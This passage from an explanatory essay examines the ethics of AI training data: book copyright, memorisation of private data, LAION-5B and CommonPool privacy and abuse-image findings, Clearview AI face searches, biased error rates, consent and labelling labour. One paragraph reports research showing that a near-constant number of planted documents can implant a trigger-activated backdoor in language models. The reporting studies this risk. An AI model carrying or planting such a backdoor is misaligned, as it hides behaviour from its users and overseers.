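This reply covers the price of a copy, but not whether authors should share in what the copies helped to create. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests why an author bargaining alone would get almost nothing. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, or one part in ten million of Chinchilla's training text. Removing it would raise the formula's data term by about three parts in 100 million, whereas removing half of all the text would raise it by 22%. (The formula treats all text as equally useful, so it probably undervalues good books.)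 Since developers can do without any one author but not without authors as a group, this favours bargaining through societies like GEMA, which already collect small sums for many people.

Courts disagree about whether unpaid licence fees count as harm. In the ROSS case, the appeal court counted damage to a fast-growing market for licensing the summaries as training data. Alsup assumed that a market for licensing books could develop, but held that copyright does not entitle authors to it. Both positions risk circular reasoning. Developers lack licences because they believe they don't need them, and authors have lost a fee only if someone had to pay it.

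### Competing with the author

Authors also fear that models trained on their books will flood the market with substitutes. Alsup compared this fear to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. He held that copyright does not protect authors against competition.

The analogy leaves out speed and cost. A schoolchild may write a novel 20 years later, but it will take her months or years, while a model can write one in an afternoon and do the same for thousands of customers. The warning in *Kadrey* concerns this difference, and the Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, accuses Alsup of glossing over the effect on the market. It is uncertain how much harm will follow. The novelist Newell told Farrell that all the AI writing she had seen was bad, but that is one person's opinion,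 and readers of routine guides or summaries may be less demanding than readers of literary fiction.

If a company trained a model only on licensed books and works whose copyright had expired, and it wrote equally well, Newell would face the same competition even though nobody had copied her novel. Her objection to competition is therefore difficult to treat as a complaint about copying. Competition may still be a good reason to tax AI companies or support writers, but a right to refuse training would protect an author's income only if so many authors refused that the models became worse.

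### Repeating private text

Training text also contains material that people never meant for a wide audience, such as an old forum post with a telephone number in it. Developers can reply that they use text that is already public, that they filter out personal details, and that models do not retain most text that appears only once in training. The comparison with human readers is also partly persuasive, since anyone could have read the post.

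This reply is much less reassuring for private text than for novels, because models can memorise what they are trained on. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, telephone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some text that had appeared in only one training document. A novelist loses little if a model repeats one sentence of her book, but one line may be enough to expose someone's address. A human reader who once saw that address is also unlikely to remember it or be asked for it by strangers. Payment does not remedy the problem either. A search engine can remove a page on request, but nobody can simply delete an example from a trained network, because its weights depend on all the examples together. The same problem is more serious for collections of faces.

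### Can developers manage with less?

Developers may soon run short of new text. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is only about eight times what Qwen3 used, so there may not be enough text for another tenfold increase.

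Training on the same text again helps for a while. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each repetition counts for less. If every reading were worth 10% less than the one before, ten readings of a trillion tokens would be worth 6.5 trillion new ones, and further readings could never bring the total above ten trillion. In practice, too much repetition can make a model worse, and it is also likely to increase memorisation.

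Synthetic data, text that a model has written for training other models, is in unlimited supply. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Elsewhere, rare features of human writing can disappear from it. Suppose that a model uses a certain idiom in one sentence in 1,000 and writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idiom, and the successor may then never learn it. Mixing in human writing reduces this danger, but then human writing is still needed. Synthetic data can also pass harmful traits from one model to another, as the experiments with number sequences showed. If the model that wrote the data learned from books taken without permission, the complaint about consent remains, and the use of those books may be harder to trace.

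More efficient learning would be the best solution because it would reduce the need for text rather than find new ways to meet it. Since 2023, a research contest called BabyLM has challenged teams to train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters. Such models can learn a good deal of grammar, but they cannot learn facts missing from their small body of text. Companies also have little reason to use less text while it is cheap, and might instead use a more efficient method to train better models on the same trillions of words.

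Licensing reduces the number of people whose work companies take without permission, but the companies still need as much text. It also affects who can compete. Anthropic's settlement equals about 1.6% of the roughly $93.5 billion that Infobae says the company raised when it listed its shares in 2026. A university or a new company could not pay that much, or buy and scan millions of books. If courts require licences for everything, rich companies will find it easiest to comply, and publishers with large catalogues will be the easiest for them to deal with. An author like Newell would probably need a collecting society to get paid at all. But free copying has so far favoured the same companies, which could take the books early and pay for them later. Fees that rise with a developer's revenue would burden newcomers less than a fixed price per book.

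## Photographs collected from the web by the billion

Unlike the novelists whose books companies copied, many people whose photographs are on the web never chose to publish them, because a friend, a school or a newspaper posted the picture. LAION, a non-profit research group, collected links to billions of photographs so that anyone could train image networks. The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces so that police could search them.

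### A collection nobody looked through

LAION-5B, released in 2022, is a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, report that they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their programs looked for images with alt-text, the short description websites can attach to a picture for blind visitors and search engines. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the images, and the programs discarded very small files and captions of fewer than five characters.

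The main filter was CLIP, a neural network made by OpenAI. It converts a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and its training makes the two lists similar when picture and caption belong together. LAION measured the match as

similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) / (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it gives 0. LAION removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, which eliminated about 90% of the original 50 billion images. The filter measured only how well a caption matched its picture, so a photograph of a passport captioned "my passport" would probably have passed.

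LAION used other networks to detect unsuitable pictures. These networks marked 3% as pornographic or similar, and LAION left most of those in the set with a tag so that researchers could decide what to do with them. It tried to remove all illegal images.

People could not have done this work, since one person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 800 years to look at each of the 5.85 billion pictures for one second. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that the set was unfinished and recommended it only for academic research. Developers still used parts of it to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

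### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. He relied mainly on hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a computer can detect a copy without anyone looking at it. Some hashes match only an identical file, while others still match after someone has resized the picture. Thiel also searched for pictures similar to known ones. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, he found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008.

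LAION withdrew the set at once and reissued it on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) reports comparing the original with 16.2 million hashes from two child protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, and removing 2,236 links. It calls this number an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of "many thousands" of such links. The number is an upper bound only for images that those organisations and Thiel had already recorded, and nobody knows how many others there were. LAION's statement that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead is better supported.

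LAION also defends publishing the set on the grounds that Thiel could examine it only because it was public. This is a good argument, because outsiders cannot check private collections at all, and Schuhmann and colleagues list some of up to 6.6 billion pairs. But publication also spread the links. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, an open data set is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the images. LAION could not recall copies that other people had made, or change models that had already trained on them. Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory therefore wanted legitimate websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

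### Passports, résumés and 100 million faces

CommonPool, a similar set released in 2023, has 12.8 billion pairs. Its makers expected it to contain sensitive material, so their download program blurs faces unless the user turns blurring off. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) used a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, 0.1% of the set, to test how well such precautions worked.

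The researchers found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital whose caption gave the child's full name and condition. They also searched for résumés by keyword. Of the 3,634 images that matched, 805 showed a legible résumé that was not an obvious fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found a real person online who matched in at least three details. The sample was a thousandth of the set, so the whole set should contain about 168,000 such résumés, and the researchers put the range at 136,000 to 200,000. Some résumés listed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

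To test the blurring, they ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. It found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own detector had found none, and people confirmed that 854 of these showed real human faces. At that rate, about 109 million of the 12.8 billion images contain faces with no blurring. Most of the missed faces were too small to identify easily, but some were large and clear. The second detector must also have missed some faces, so the true number is probably higher.

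Hong and colleagues argue that people disclose things for a purpose, in reply to the common defence that everything in such collections was already public. An applicant who posts her résumé wants an employer to read it, which is not the same as agreeing to its use in training an image generator. Most of the résumés they could date went online before 2022, when few people had heard of such systems. The GDPR protects personal data even when they are public, whereas California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

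Opting out helps little, because people first have to discover that they are in the dataset. One person who found their medical records in LAION-5B asked for them to be removed, and a LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

### Planted examples

Outsiders can also tamper with a collection that nobody can check by eye. LAION-5B consists of links, so whoever controls a linked website can replace a harmless picture after LAION has listed it. In 2023, after researchers had warned of such attacks, LAION calculated hashes of all its images so that users could detect substitutions. It later used the same hashes to find the abuse images.

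Making a collection larger may not protect it from planted examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Roughly the same number of planted documents was enough for every size of model, even though the largest trained on about 43 times as much text as the smallest, so an attacker would not need to control a fixed share of the text.

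A larger training set therefore makes the planted documents harder to find without making the attack harder. Leading chatbots are probably much larger than the models in this experiment, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

### Seventy billion faces for the police

Clearview also collects public images, but it uses them to identify people. Its network converts each picture of a face into a list of numbers and is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. When police submit a photograph, the program finds the most similar lists and shows officers the pictures they came from.

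Fortune (2020) reported that Clearview AI had 3 billion images from sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now puts the figure at more than 70 billion, an average of over eight for every person alive. Clearview told investors in 2022 that it wanted almost everyone in the world to be identifiable, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images* (2022). Police searches doubled to 2 million in the year to mid-2024, by the company's own count in Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*.

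Such a large database is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains more people who look like that person. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per 100 million comparisons between different people, a search of 3 million police photographs would produce 0.03 false matches on average, and a search of 70 billion images would produce 700. A company can reduce the number by requiring a closer match. The danger is greatest when the real culprit is not in the database, because the best match is then always an innocent person.

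Regulators have repeatedly found Clearview's collection illegal. Italy fined it €20 million in 2022 (IAPP, 2022), as did Greece and France, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Britain's data protection regulator fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that British privacy law did not apply to the company, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025. Clearview's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). In that appeal, Clearview argues that it only supplies a search tool and does not itself monitor anyone's behaviour, and that the deletion order would put it out of business (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

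In Canada, Clearview told an appeal court that it could not keep British Columbians out of its database or find those already in it. The judge pointed out that, after a lawsuit in Illinois, the company had stopped collecting images of that state's residents and blocked searches for them. In February 2026 the court upheld an order for Clearview to stop collecting British Columbians' images and delete those it had (Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*).

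American plaintiffs had agreed to a settlement that would have given them a 23% stake in Clearview, so they would have gained most if the company did well. A federal appeals court rejected the settlement in 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges objected to approving such "meager" benefits without the consent of a representative of the nationwide group.

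### Mistaken for someone else

Several people have suffered because police trusted a false match, but Clearview's system was not involved in all of these cases:

| Person | Place and year | System | What police did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | DataWorks Plus | Held him for about 30 hours over stolen watches |
| Randal Reid | Georgia, 2022 | Clearview AI | Jailed him for six days over thefts in Louisiana |
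| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | DataWorks Plus | Held her for about 11 hours over a carjacking, when she was eight months pregnant |
| Shaun Thompson | London, 2024 | NEC | Detained him and threatened to arrest him |

All four are black. Thompson says he showed officers his bank cards and passport, but they still believed the computer. According to *Responding to today's judgment*, a statement by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, he later received a payment from the police but lost a court case against their use of the cameras and plans to appeal.

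Police officers decide whether to arrest someone after a false match, so defenders of the technology can fairly blame careless policing. In Williams's case, a security guard who had not seen the theft picked him out of a set of photographs. This was not independent evidence, because the computer had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the thief in the video, and anyone comparing the photographs with the video was likely to choose him too. In 2024 Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people on the basis of a face match alone, or of a photo line-up that directly followed one. That rule addresses the human error however accurate the software is.

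Mistakes can also do damage when no one is arrested. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a case where some Clearview results showed a different man and his family, and US Department of Homeland Security databases then linked those pictures to the person under investigation.

### Why errors fall unequally

Training reduces a network's total error, so a group that supplies few examples has little influence on the weights. If 95% of the faces in a training set belong to group A and the rest to group B, learning small differences between A's faces reduces the error much more than learning those between B's. The network may then assign similar lists of numbers to different people from group B and confuse them with one another more often.

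A single accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose the network wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs of strangers in group A and 2% in group B, and the test contains the same 95 to 5 mixture as the training set. The overall false-match rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%, which looks excellent even though the rate is 20 times as high for group B as for group A.

In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person, so these results are weak evidence about the accuracy of police searches. They are also out of date. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, Microsoft's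 error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to 1.5%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs in 2019 and found that they differed greatly. Many produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others, but some of the most accurate search programs showed almost no difference. Programs from China did relatively well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, though the agency had not examined the data.

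The gaps have not disappeared. In December 2025, Britain's Home Office published tests of the program police used to search their national database. At a low cut-off, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. For black women the rate was 9.9%. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in independent testing. A buyer therefore needs test results for the particular program and cut-off it will use.

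### Fairer recognition, less privacy

The obvious way to narrow the gap is to train the network on more faces from the groups it recognises badly. This means either getting people's consent or using their photographs without permission. In 2019 IBM released about a million photographs from Flickr to help make face recognition fairer, and many of the people in them did not know their pictures were being used. Correcting the errors this way would require the groups most harmed by them to give up more privacy.

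They may not even want the correction. A program that recognises black Londoners as reliably as white ones would make cases like Thompson's rarer, but it would also help police follow black Londoners who have done nothing wrong. Greater accuracy helps people whom the police would search for anyway, while people who object to the searches lose one of their best arguments.

This conflict is less severe for testing than for training. In 2025, Sony's researchers published 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from around the world, all of whom had consented. A set this size can reveal large differences in error between groups, though it is far too small to train a modern network. Companies therefore have no good excuse for failing to measure unequal error, even if correcting it requires data that are harder to obtain fairly.

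Unequal error can also affect privacy directly. The faces that the network missed, and so left unblurred in CommonPool, were on average smaller, came from darker pictures (a matter of image brightness, not skin colour) and looked younger than those that were blurred.

### Can anyone agree to an unknown use?

Müller thinks that even asking people's permission first would not solve the problem, because no one can tell them what their data may later reveal. He gives the example of intensive care units for premature babies, where hospitals used monitors mainly to set off alarms. When researchers analysed the continuous recordings, they found early signs of life-threatening conditions that no doctor had known to look for. Similar analysis of other records might reveal someone's politics or sexuality, perhaps before they have admitted it to themselves.

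Medical research is a good test of this argument, because volunteers often agree to studies that no one has planned yet. Between 2006 and 2010, about 500,000 people gave blood samples and health information to UK Biobank, a British research collection. They agreed to health research in general, supervised by an independent body, with a right to withdraw. Most ethicists accept such *broad consent*. The volunteers could not know what the research would find, but they knew its purpose, who would control it and how to withdraw.

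Müller's argument would be too strong if it ruled this out. It is more convincing as a warning about consent without such limits. In 1990, researchers at Arizona State University began collecting blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who believed it was for diabetes research. The form they signed was vague and didn't tell them what kinds of study to expect. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university paid $700,000 in a settlement in 2010.

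Web photographs lack every safeguard that makes broad consent acceptable. Nobody asked the people in them for permission, no independent body decides who may use LAION-5B, and withdrawing from a trained network is practically impossible. The main fault is therefore the lack of safeguards rather than the failure to foresee the uses, since a company could have offered limits and a way to withdraw without knowing how the photographs would be used.

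Müller is still right about one problem that broad consent cannot solve: refusing to contribute a picture to the training set does not protect a person from the network's inferences. For example, a network may learn from 10,000 willing volunteers to detect an illness from a face, and someone can then apply it to a person who refused to take part.

### What analysts can promise

Müller makes a similar case against promises of anonymity. A person's nationality usually reveals little, but it may identify her if she is the only Icelander in a small town's records. He argues that a data set that provably revealed nothing about anyone in it would contain no information.

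He sees a partial remedy in *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that results reveal general patterns but little about any individual. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. On heads she tells the truth, and on tails she answers at random. Suppose that 20% of people have used an illegal drug. The expected share of "yes" answers is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%

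A researcher who sees 35% can subtract the 25 points due to chance and double the rest, which gives the correct 20%. But no one can be sure what a particular "yes" means.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from one person's answer, but they can still learn something. Müller's description of the method as a guarantee that no one can get from the published output back to private data is therefore a little too strong. Someone who has used the drug says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who has not says it 25% of the time. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that a person has used it from 20% to 0.15/0.35, or 43%. More noise would protect respondents better, but the researcher would then need more people to get an accurate result. Users of the method have to decide how much they will let others learn about each person.

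The method suits researchers studying a population. It can't help with Clearview's database, because a face search is useful only if it identifies an individual. Lawmakers have to decide whether to allow such searches. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the untargeted collection of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, whether or not anyone could have given informed consent.

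### The people who have to look

Programs can collect pictures without help, but people have to teach other programs which pictures are unsuitable. LAION could remove links to abuse images without viewing them only because analysts at child protection organisations had already viewed and listed them. LAION concluded that its automatic filters were not reliable enough alone and advised other developers to use these lists. Checking the 3% of LAION-5B that its networks marked as unsuitable would mean viewing about 175 million pictures, which would take one person 244 years of full-time work at ten seconds per picture.

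Companies often send such work to poorer countries. In January 2023, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had paid the company Sama to have workers in Kenya label passages describing sexual abuse, murder and torture, to train a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. In a separate project, Sama delivered 1,400 disturbing images, some of which showed the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI said it had never asked for such pictures, and Sama ended the work early.

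Ordinary labelling is less distressing but can also pay badly. Tens of thousands of people sorted photographs for ImageNet, the collection researchers used to train AlexNet. They worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that offers tiny paid tasks. A 2018 study by Kotaro Hara and colleagues found that the median worker there earned about $2 an hour, partly because time spent looking for tasks was unpaid.

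The workers accepted the jobs, and the pay may be better than anything else available to them. Companies can cite this in reply, but it is a poor defence of the conditions, because a person who has never spent nine hours a day reading about torture cannot easily judge beforehand what it will do to her. Sama also said that it offered counselling, though some workers told Perrigo that the sessions were unhelpful and hard to attend. OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total, and the company was then raising billions, so shorter shifts, higher pay and proper psychological care would have been a minor expense.
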